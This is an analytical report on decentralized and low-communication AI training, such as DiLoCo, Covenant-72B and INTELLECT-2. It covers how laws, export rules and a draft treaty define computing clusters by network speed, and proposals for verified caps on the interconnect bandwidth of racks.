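A 1% difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in computation, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. In the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to conventional training, loss is proportional to *N*^(−0.095), where *N* is the number of parameters. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so computation is proportional to *N*². Making up for a loss that is 1.1% too high therefore takes 1.011^(2/0.095) ≈ 1.26 times as much computation.

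The penalty shrinks as models grow, but it may not disappear. According to the fitted curves, DiLoCo with four groups should overtake conventional training at roughly 4 billion parameters, but in the test at 10 billion it was still 0.3% behind. Frontier models are far larger, so these curves don't give a reliable estimate of their penalty.

The same study tested no more than eight groups, so there is less evidence about larger numbers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the study to estimate that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 64 groups would need 2.25 times as much computation as one group, and 10,000 groups about six times as much.

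The first DiLoCo experiments included a test with 64 groups, each of which added its own chips and data. Going from eight groups to 64 multiplied the computation by eight but lowered perplexity by less than 1%. The model had 150 million parameters and probably had little use for so much computation, so the result is better evidence about small models than about large numbers of groups.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team reports that its models match conventionally trained ones. Its text scores support this. With 9 billion parameters, the average was 68.0, compared with 67.8 for conventional training. On tasks with images, the models scored about one to two points lower at all three sizes in the main comparison, but a longer run with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens showed no such gap. Doubling the number of groups from eight to 16 lowered the image score of a 2-billion-parameter model from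 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and more data to reduce this loss.

Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than conventional training does, and that the best batch size grows with the number of groups. This could offset part of the penalty. Since batch size limits how many chips can usefully join a run, low-communication training might let more chips join even where the network is fast.

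### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test over the public internet, in which a model with 72 billion parameters was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could take part, but each participant, or peer, was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Up to 20 peers contributed to each update, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

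The peers trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) at a time, then uploaded compressed updates to cloud storage and downloaded each other's. SparseLoCo compressed each update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. The pause between rounds averaged 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet.

Open participation has its own drawbacks. A program called a validator checked whether each update improved the model and rejected those that seemed faulty or copied. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 of the updates went into the model, so almost a third of the submitted work was unused. At one point, the developers had to extend the training schedule because too few peers were taking part.

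The model is about as good as older models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with Llama 2's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the comparison is not controlled, since the models used different data and training recipes. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it doesn't put a model near the current frontier.

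By the rule of thumb, training Covenant-72B took 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the European threshold and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. A single GB200 NVL72 rack could do slightly more in 90 days. Covenant-72B shows that scattered servers can train a large model together, but their combined capacity was small.

Eight B200s are equivalent to roughly 20 H100s, so hardly any threshold for individual facilities would have covered the peers. A rule based on facility size alone would not cover runs of this kind. Spreading much larger runs in the same way would require extra computation.

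### Why each group still needs fast links

Every method in the table splits the data between groups of chips and gives each group a complete copy of the model. Training within each group is conventional, so its chips still need fast links. According to the original DiLoCo paper, each group's chips must be in one place, but each group needs only a fraction of the total.

Memory sets the minimum size of a group. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.15 terabytes, which fits in the roughly 1.5 terabytes of eight B200s. DeepSeek-V3, with 685 billion parameters, would need 11 terabytes, which would fit in a GB200 rack with 13.8 terabytes but not in an eight-GPU server.

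The outer update also needs memory. Douillard and colleagues calculate that DiLoCo needs two thirds more than conventional training, because each group also has to keep the last shared model and the momentum. In the streaming version, a group can keep most of this extra data in cheaper CPU memory and load one piece at a time, which cuts the extra GPU memory needed to about 2%. Covenant-72B's peers similarly moved data in and out of GPU memory between the training and exchange phases.

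The scale-up domain therefore remains a useful building block even when it doesn't limit the run. A rack that holds a whole copy of the model can form a group by itself, while an operator with smaller domains has to join several over a scale-out network. But the quality penalty is a reason to make groups as large as an operator's fast networks allow. An operator with eight halls would normally make each hall a group, and would gain nothing by dividing the halls into hundreds of single-rack groups.

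Some researchers are trying to do without complete copies of the model. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research split the layers of a model with 8 billion parameters between machines on the internet and compressed the activations up to a hundredfold. This approach becomes easier in one respect as models grow, because computation increases with the square of the layer width, while traffic between layers increases only in proportion to the width. If it worked for frontier models, even chips with little memory could contribute, and the domain would lose some of its value as a building block. So far, the evidence comes from models that fit on a single server.

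### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over slow links because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks. The chips that generate these attempts don't exchange gradients, but they need a recent copy of the model and send back text.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 (2025) was the largest example Epoch AI had found by December 2025. More than 800 nodes helped train a model with 32 billion parameters. A copy of a model that size takes 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes only 0.4 MB at four bytes per token. Most of the traffic therefore consists of copies of the model sent to the machines that write the attempts, and all of them can receive the same file.

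In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines that generate text don't have to wait for a new copy of the model either. They keep working with a copy that is often two to five training steps old while the next one is being sent.

Generating text takes fewer operations per token than training on it, but it takes more chip time because memory speed limits it. INTELLECT-2 also discarded sets of attempts that all scored the same, since they contained no information about what to improve. As a result, the chips that generated the attempts used four times as much computation as the chips that updated the model.

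An inspector who counted only the chips that exchange gradients would thus have recorded a fifth of the computation. For a threshold on total training compute, it makes more sense to include the chips that generated the attempts, because the model could not have learned without them. The boundary is still hard to draw, because developers also train models on text that other models wrote earlier, sometimes for a different purpose. A rule would have to specify how far back to count.

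An operator can also switch a site between writing attempts and serving users without changing any hardware. Declaring a site's full capacity would be more practical than declaring only the part currently contributing to a run.

INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence that this approach produces better models. Kryś, Sharma and Egan note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that it seemed to perform worse in later tests than the model it started from, though they don't know whether distributing the training was the cause. Prime Intellect used a centralized setup for INTELLECT-3, a larger run.

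### How far internet training could grow

Kryś and colleagues separate two developments that people often confuse in policy debates. In "distributed" training, a single organization coordinates chips at several distant sites. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centers. In "decentralised" training, members of a community contribute the chips and nobody is in charge. The technical methods overlap, but a regulator knows whom to contact about a distributed run and may not know for a decentralised one.

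Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, while frontier training has recently grown fivefold per year. In its projection, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031, if both trends continued. Covenant-72B doesn't extend the trend by much, because its 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP is within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest earlier runs.

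Epoch AI considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle than finding enough chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the time, with less than 2% of them in the largest data center, but volunteers could offer only a fraction of the rest. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training network that sustained that rate for 100 days would perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The machines that secure Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same investment in AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI infers from these two cases that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

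One of its inputs looks wrong, Epoch AI's estimate that the network behind Covenant-72B had a useful speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Lidin and colleagues report that each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, which makes 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes. For 20 peers, that is about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. The lower figure fits the projection better, since Folding@home was about 30 times as fast.

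Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The Bitcoin comparison is the weakest part of the argument for large growth, because miners earn money directly from their machines. But the Covenant-72B project rewarded its peers through a blockchain, so payment is at least possible.

Kryś and colleagues worry more about who could control such runs than about whether the runs reach the frontier. Low-communication methods could spread advanced capabilities to more developers. They could also make it easier to divide a run between cloud providers so that no provider sees a workload above a regulatory threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They recommend that providers check their customers' identities and share information.

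They also worry that there would be no obvious way to shut down a fully decentralized network. No training system was fully decentralized when they wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, but it still relied on a validator to choose the updates and on Cloudflare's storage service to distribute them, so a regulator would have had somewhere to intervene.

Kryś and colleagues also see benefits. Community-owned models could reduce the concentration of power in a few companies, and hospitals or car owners, for example, might contribute to training without handing over their data. They don't expect the amount of compute to matter less, because communicating less often doesn't reduce the computation a model needs. Large companies can adopt the same methods with far more chips, and export controls on chips would remain relevant.

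The two analyses differ mainly in emphasis. Epoch AI's numbers suggest that a register of large data centers would cover frontier training for the rest of the decade. But its Folding@home estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is twice the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so volunteers could eventually train such a model without using a large data center.

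## How have laws and treaty drafts used network speed to define a cluster?

US officials and treaty drafters have defined a cluster as machines joined by links above a stated speed. The speed was 100 gigabits per second in a 2023 executive order, 300 in a rule proposed in 2024, and 25 in a draft treaty. None of these definitions is in force. A US export rule that took effect in November 2026 adds up computing capacity across "linked data centers" and doesn't appear to set a speed. Depending on the definition, the same chips can count as one cluster, two or 200.

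### A stated speed between machines

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order covered clusters whose machines were in a single data center, were "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). "Transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link.

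The order didn't specify a number format or exclude sparse speeds, so its limit of 10²⁰ operations per second could correspond to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, 50,000 at 8 bits, or 25,000 at the sparse 8-bit speed.

The single-data-center condition left a large gap in the reporting requirement. Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s had a 16-bit speed of 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, but it occupied five data centers. If Meta had divided the chips evenly, each one would have had about 2.6 × 10¹⁹, far below the limit. The order didn't define "datacenter", so Meta could have argued that it had nothing to report.

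The same wording appeared in a provision on foreign customers of US cloud companies. The provision covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but only if the training used such a cluster. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the provision would not have covered a run split between two sites that were each below 10²⁰ operations per second, however large the run was.

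In September 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed implementing the order through quarterly reports. It would have raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s, specified that the 10²⁰ operations per second be counted "without sparsity", and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. Under this version, Meta's five buildings would have been one reportable cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

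Dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter probably mattered more than raising the speed threshold. Servers with NVIDIA's A100, the chip before the H100, typically had a 200 Gbit/s adapter per chip, and H100 servers have 400 Gbit/s, so the new threshold fell between the two generations. But an operator would have needed about 320,000 A100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

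President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

### A limit on the chip's own links

US export controls used link speed earlier and for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, tried to keep chips suited to large clusters out of China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips that exceeded a performance limit and also had fast connections to other chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the link limit was 600 GB/s, totaled across all of a chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding links to volatile memory.

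NVIDIA's A100 had 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and the H100 had 900 GB/s. The company responded to the limit with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with 400 GB/s each. The H800 stayed below the limit even after adding the 128 GB/s of its ordinary connection to the rest of the server, and its peak speed for AI arithmetic was the same as the H100's.

The limit did little to prevent large clusters because it was far above the speed of the networks that join servers. It allowed 300 GB/s, or 2,400 Gbit/s, in each direction, six times what a 400 Gbit/s network adapter can carry. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s almost as efficiently as NVIDIA later trained the same model on H100s, so the H800's slower NVLink probably reduced efficiency only slightly.

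The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link limit a year later. Chips above the performance limit, including the H800, now needed a license regardless of link speed. For less powerful chips, the bureau added a limit on performance density, which is performance divided by chip area. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get similar performance. The link limit had also been meant to restrict what buyers could combine.

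### Cubic feet, campuses and linked data centers

The 2022 export rule also restricted exports for supercomputers in China, which it defined by performance and volume. JD Supra quotes the definition as a computing "system" with at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet or less. An envelope 6.5 feet high, about the height of a rack, could cover a floor 80 feet square.

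Thirty-five GB200 NVL72 racks reach 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision and fit easily into that space. But an operator could give each rack more than about 180 square feet of floor, and then no envelope would contain 35 racks, however large the hall. Longer cables would still let all the racks train one model. The definition therefore suits the compact scientific machines of its time better than AI data centers.

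Researchers who track AI hardware from outside also define a cluster by location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) defines an AI supercomputer as a system that can support the training of large AI models and stands on one contiguous campus. This definition is practical for a dataset built from public information because outsiders can see a campus but not its wiring. It counts the buildings of Meta's Prometheus in New Albany as one system, but a Gemini training run spread across two Google campuses would count as using two.

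The newest US rule counts the computing capacity that a data center provides to certain customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as aligning the controls on remote access to chips with those on shipping them. Previously, data centers abroad could rent computing power to Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not subject to the export rules.

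Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. An H100 has 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. At 40% utilization, these would perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about a quarter of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

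Multiplying speed by the number of bits removes most of the ambiguity about number formats. A GB200 chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so it has 40,000 TPP either way. A GB200 rack has 2.88 million TPP, and a customer crosses the threshold with the fifth rack. But a Rubin chip has 64,000 TPP at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits. The export rules use the highest value, so two Vera Rubin racks are enough to cross the threshold.

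The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centers are networked "to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". Cloud companies routinely connect their data centers this way for reliability, so two sites may count as linked even if they have never trained a model together. It is less clear whether the definition covers two sites that exchange gradients over a private line but keep their storage and customers separate.

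The two law firms also describe the customers differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies", while Wiley Rein refers to power provided to "an entity". A data center that rents 500 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies exceeds the threshold only if the ten rentals are added together. The rule has been in force since November 19, 2026, and the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

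### A treaty draft with a very low floor

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would require states to move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. No state has adopted it. The draft, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders, defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate hosts exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

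The draft's examples include one GB200 NVL72, three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, and 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips. Two H100 servers would be exactly at the limit, so they would be allowed.

MIRI's commentary bases the number 16 on how much training the treaty would tolerate. The treaty would require oversight of training above 10²² FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁴. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. The rule would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. MIRI expects data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and groups of fewer than 100 quite difficult. It acknowledges that people could build an unmonitored cluster from "loose" chips, and proposes that states make a reasonable effort to track sales.

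The 25 Gbit/s limit in this definition excludes few groups of chips, because a single modern server adapter exceeds it, and so do 30 hosts with ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections. The clause about working together covers most of the groups with slower links. For example, two 16-chip groups in different towns would count as one cluster if an operator used a low-communication method to train across them over a 1 Gbit/s line. Each server that trained Covenant-72B would qualify even without that clause, because its eight B200s exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

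The one flaw in MIRI's wording is that, read literally, it covers chips with no network between them. It applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, so 17 H100s in 17 countries would qualify. The commentary refers to "sets of interconnected chips", which is surely what MIRI intended.

| Definition | Status in December 2026 | What makes chips one unit | GB200 NVL72 racks needed to qualify |
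|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | One data center and a network over 100 Gbit/s | 556 at 16 bits |
| Commerce reporting rule | Proposed in 2024, not adopted | A network over 300 Gbit/s | 556 at 16 bits |
| Export rules, "supercomputer" | In force | A "system" within 41,600 cubic feet | 35 |
| Export rule on remote access | In force | One data center, or linked data centers | 5 |
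| MIRI's draft treaty | Draft | One location, over 25 Gbit/s in total between hosts, or joint work | 1 |
| Pilz and colleagues | Research dataset | One contiguous campus | Depends on the largest system at the time |

### The method behind the speed thresholds

The definitions that use a network speed all group chips by the same procedure. Links at or below the chosen speed are ignored, and chips that can still reach each other, directly or through other chips and network switches, form one unit, which mathematicians call a connected component. A regulator adds up the capacity of the chips in each unit and compares the total with the reporting limit.

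Raising the minimum speed can split a group of chips but never merge two groups, so every group defined by a higher minimum fits inside one defined by a lower minimum. An operator could therefore declare racks within sites and sites within a larger network, without listing any chip in two groups at the same level.

A rule can combine this procedure with location in opposite ways. Executive Order 14110 required a cluster's machines to be in one data center, so considering location could only make a cluster smaller. In MIRI's draft, being in one place is sufficient, so two servers on the same floor count as one cluster even if no cable connects them. This is sensible because a technician could install the cable in minutes.

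### Two sites at three speeds

Suppose an operator has two sites, each with 100 GB200 NVL72 racks, joined by a single 100 Gbit/s line. Here, the speed of a link means the most that one chip could send over it if no other chip were using it. That speed is 7.2 terabits per second (Tbit/s) over NVLink inside a rack, 400 Gbit/s through the chip's network adapter between racks, and 100 Gbit/s between the sites.

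| Threshold | Links that remain | Number of units | Chips per unit | H100-equivalents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | All | 1 (both sites) | 14,400 | 36,400 |
| 300 Gbit/s | NVLink and network adapters | 2 (one per site) | 7,200 | 18,200 |
| 5 Tbit/s | NVLink only | 200 (one per rack) | 72 | 182 |

If a treaty required states to declare every cluster above 20,000 H100-equivalents, the operator would have to declare both sites at the lowest threshold and nothing at the other two.

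The middle threshold gives the right answer for conventional training. The gradients of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 65 seconds to travel over the link between the sites, but the two sites together could compute a training step in about three seconds. The lowest threshold is more accurate for low-communication methods. Streaming DiLoCo would need about 5 Gbit/s for the same model, if its savings hold at that size, and tests with two groups have shown almost no loss of quality. The highest threshold would be right only if a training run had to fit in one rack, but runs on GB200s have used around a thousand racks.

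### Per cable, per chip or in total

In the example, a threshold of 5 Tbit/s makes the rack the unit only because speed is measured per chip. NVLink's 7.2 Tbit/s is the sum of 18 ports at 400 Gbit/s each, and each port is as fast as the chip's network adapter. If the threshold applied to each port, no link would reach 5 Tbit/s and the operator would have 14,400 units of one chip. If it applied to the total bandwidth between groups, the 72 adapters of a rack would carry 28.8 Tbit/s, and all the racks at a site would form one unit.

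Neither the executive order nor the Commerce proposal specified how to measure network speed. The network that Araujo and colleagues describe, which OpenAI used for a run on 75,000 GPUs, can divide each GPU's 800 Gbit/s connection into eight links of 100 Gbit/s. If the thresholds of "over 100 Gbit/s" and over 300 Gbit/s applied to individual links, none of these links would meet either one, and one of the largest known training clusters could have fallen outside both definitions.

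A limit on individual links is also easy to avoid between sites. If the operator in the example replaced the single line with 100 lines of the same speed, each would still be below 300 Gbit/s, but together they would carry 10 Tbit/s and transfer the same gradients in 0.65 seconds. Dividing that total by the 7,200 chips at a site would be just as misleading. It gives only 1.4 Gbit/s per chip, but gradient traffic between sites doesn't grow with the number of chips.

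The best measure for gradient traffic is the total capacity at the narrowest point between two groups. MIRI's draft comes closest to this because it adds up the bandwidth between hosts. But a fixed threshold for that total puts a few slow office machines and a national network in the same category if both exceed it. That is acceptable for a treaty meant to cover almost everything, but less acceptable for a register that has to distinguish between large clusters.

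Whether a threshold counts traffic in one direction or both can also decide the result. An Ironwood chip sends 4.8 Tbit/s to the other chips in its pod and receives as much. At a threshold of 5 Tbit/s, a full pod would count as 9,216 separate chips if the speed is measured one way, but as a single unit if both directions are added together. The 2022 export rule specified that its limit covered both directions, but the two reporting rules did not specify how to measure speed in this respect.

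### Installed speed and actual use

A link's speed depends partly on how it is configured. The same fiber can carry 100 Gbit/s or many times more, depending on the transceivers at its ends, and an operator can slow a switch port in software. The 2022 export rule addressed this for chips. According to ArentFox Schiff, the limit covered chips that had 600 GB/s or were "programmable to have" it, so NVIDIA could not have complied by using a setting that customers could reverse.

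For whole networks, counting every link an operator could switch on would join many clusters that never work together, because data centers have backup lines and cloud companies move customers' work between sites. Counting only links in use would let an operator turn off a link before an inspection and turn it on again afterwards. MIRI's draft includes chips that meet either test.

The remote-access rule depends on use, so a data center's legal status can change without any change to its hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement also applies if a data center starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived. Measuring use suits a rule about customers, but a register of what could be combined into one training run needs to record installed capacity, because an operator can start a joint run by changing the software.

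### Indirect connections

Transitive connection prevents an operator from splitting a cluster on paper by placing a switch between its halves. But large data centers commonly have internet connections of 100 Gbit/s or more, and the internet's main lines are at least as fast. Taken literally, a transitive rule with a threshold of 25 Gbit/s would therefore count most of the world's large data centers as a single cluster.

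The executive order avoided this by counting only machines within a single data center. The Commerce proposal dropped that limit and kept only the phrase "data center networking", which excludes the public internet but may or may not include private lines between sites. Google's storage network, which also links its sites, would be hard to classify.

A regulator could instead limit a cluster to equipment that one operator controls. Two companies could then train a model together over a leased line and declare separate clusters. This rule can also make a cluster too large, because a cloud company may rent parts of one network to customers who can't reach each other's chips. Those chips are still physically connected, and only software settings keep them apart.

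### Ethernet inside the rack

A domain can't always be defined by the name of its links, such as NVLink or ICI, though that would be simpler. Some manufacturers now use Ethernet, the usual scale-out technology, for scale-up links as well. AMD's Helios carries the traffic between its 72 chips over Ethernet. Intel's Gaudi 3 chip has 24 Ethernet ports of 200 Gbit/s each. In a standard server, 21 of them lead to the other seven chips and three lead to the outside network. All 24 ports have the same speed and use the same basic technology, so only the cabling shows which ones belong to the domain.

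A rule that named NVLink would cover NVIDIA's racks but miss AMD's, while a rule that exempted Ethernet would exempt both the links inside AMD's Helios rack and the network between thousands of NVIDIA racks. A rule based on speed per chip works better, because a Helios chip can send data about nine times as fast inside its rack as a 1,600 Gbit/s adapter could carry it out.

But any fixed speed threshold becomes outdated as networks get faster. Network adapters have gone from 400 Gbit/s per chip in many H100 and GB200 clusters to 1,600 Gbit/s for Rubin. Two more doublings would bring them to 6.4 Tbit/s, and a threshold of 5 Tbit/s would then no longer separate one rack from the next. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to update its criteria regularly, and MIRI's draft lets the treaty's inspection agency revise the definition of a cluster.

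## Could verified limits on outside links make the domain a real boundary?

A verified cap on the links out of each rack could, in practice, confine a conventional training run to one rack. Whether it would also stop low-communication training depends on how tight the cap is, and the caps proposed so far differ by a factor of 1,000. The tightest would interfere with serving text from a modern rack, while the loosest might barely slow low-communication training of a model that fits in one rack.

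Researchers call a cap on outside links an interconnect limit. It would require operators to slow their networks so that chips could still run models for users (inference) but could no longer combine for large training runs. The speed thresholds in laws and treaty drafts, by contrast, classify networks that operators have already built.

### Fixed sets and throttled cables

Kulp and colleagues introduced the "fixed set" in a 2024 paper for RAND, a US research organization. As O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe it, the manufacturer would assemble a group of chips and authorize each one in advance to exchange data at high speed only with the others. Links to the outside would remain but be very slow. A secure component in the hardware would test the connections, and the chips would stop working if someone added another chip or altered the firmware, the built-in software that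 controls them.

In a more flexible version, each chip has a cryptographic identity and connects only to chips whose identities it has checked, up to a limit that a regulator can raise or lower. Both versions depend on tamper-resistant hardware features. Both must also allow broken chips to be replaced, which happens regularly in large clusters, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to admit replacements securely as an open problem.

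Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set to chips already in use. The operator keeps fast links within groups of about a hundred chips and sends all other traffic through a special network device. A physical switch sets the device to either a normal speed, such as 400 Gbit/s, or a very low one, such as 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors watch the switch with cameras and visit at random times. They don't need to see the model, its training data or any code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a system could be ready in less than two years.

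### Where the figure of 1 Mbit/s comes from

The cap has to lie between what inference needs and what training needs. Scher and Thiergart calculate both amounts for Llama 3.1 405B on a group of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model in Meta's training run.

During inference, only text has to enter and leave the group. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of input per second, so 128 GPUs could read about 40,000:

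40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 KB/s

The model writes only about a fifth as fast as it reads, so reading determines how much bandwidth the group needs.

Conventional training needs 131 GB/s in each direction for the same group, about 1.5 million times the inference traffic. Low-communication methods reduce this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that the groups exchange updates only every 100 steps and compress each update a hundredfold, which leaves 13.1 MB/s, or 154 times the inference traffic. They call this adjustment a large source of error. One reason is that the evidence for hundredfold compression came from fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an already trained model.

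The proposed cap of 1 Mbit/s (125 KB/s) in each direction leaves some room above the 85 KB/s for inference and would make the low-communication run about 100 times slower.

The groups could also divide the model's layers among themselves and exchange activations instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider a model designed to keep this traffic small, with 5,000 activations per token at 16 bits each. The cap would limit training to 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that rate a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's, which processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

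A permanent cap of 1 Mbit/s would make the chips useless for inference too, because the operator has to load the model first, and loading Llama's 812 GB would take 75 days. The device therefore has to allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps one every 48 hours. At 400 Gbit/s, loading the model would take only about 16 seconds. But a full set of gradients is as large as the model, so someone has to supervise what passes through during each fast transfer.

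### A test on four GPUs

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried the approach on two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100s, and linked the servers by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet. A small program on each server recorded the traffic between them.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training, two small models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, otherwise almost none |
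| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s |

They concluded that a limit of 1 MB/s would separate training from inference on this equipment. Video generation also stayed below the limit. It produced less traffic than image generation because each video took so much computation that the servers rarely had anything to send.

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic of a training run from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts still stood out clearly. A hard cap would also have slowed it. At 1 MB/s, sending DiLoCo's 100 GB would take 28 hours. The conventional run must have lasted only about an hour and a half, since it sent 10 TB at roughly 2 GB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the compressed versions of DiLoCo, which a cap would slow less.

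The limit of 1 MB/s is eight times the cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed. The difference per chip is much larger, because their cap applied to 128 chips and the new one applies to a server with two. Each chip could send about 1 KB/s under their cap and 500 KB/s under the new one.

A test on four GPUs can show that the meter works and that ordinary training is easy to recognize, but it provides little evidence about a commercial cluster. The test servers handled one text request every two seconds, which is a very light load. Each server could also hold the whole model it was serving, while companies often spread one model over dozens of GPUs in many servers, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note. The training figures may overstate what training requires, because the software split the parameters over both servers and had to collect them again for every pass through the model.

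The meter took a reading only every 15 seconds, too infrequently to show individual exchanges, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin added an alarm that triggers when traffic exceeds 2 GB in an hour. That averages about 0.56 MB/s, so a server producing images continuously at 700 KB/s would set it off.

Loading a model also exceeded the limit, as expected. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending each model through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check the model before passing it on. They point out that loading moves data in only one direction, while training needs both. A device that allowed fast transfers into a group but not out of it would therefore remove much of the risk.

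In 2026, the engineering firm Amodo brought the idea closer to real equipment with a prototype that, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, limits the bandwidth of individual trays, the servers that slide into a rack. It enforces the limit with data processing units, which are network adapters with their own processors. These are harder for the operator to manipulate than a program running on the server. The prototype does not address what speed the limit should be set to.

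### Faster chips narrow the margin

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate the traffic of a modern 72-GPU group that serves DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token:

72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

This is more than their own limit of 1 MB/s and 11 times the cap of 1 Mbit/s. The speed per GPU is 32 times what Scher and Thiergart assumed in 2024, partly because the chips are faster and partly because the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

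Such a model needs almost the same training traffic as Llama. Its gradients total 1.34 TB, so a group that exchanges them every 10 seconds needs 134 GB/s in each direction. If low-communication methods cut this by the same factor of 10,000, the remaining 13.4 MB/s is only about ten times the inference traffic, compared with 154 times in the original example. A cap just high enough for text would then slow low-communication training about tenfold, which a determined state might accept.

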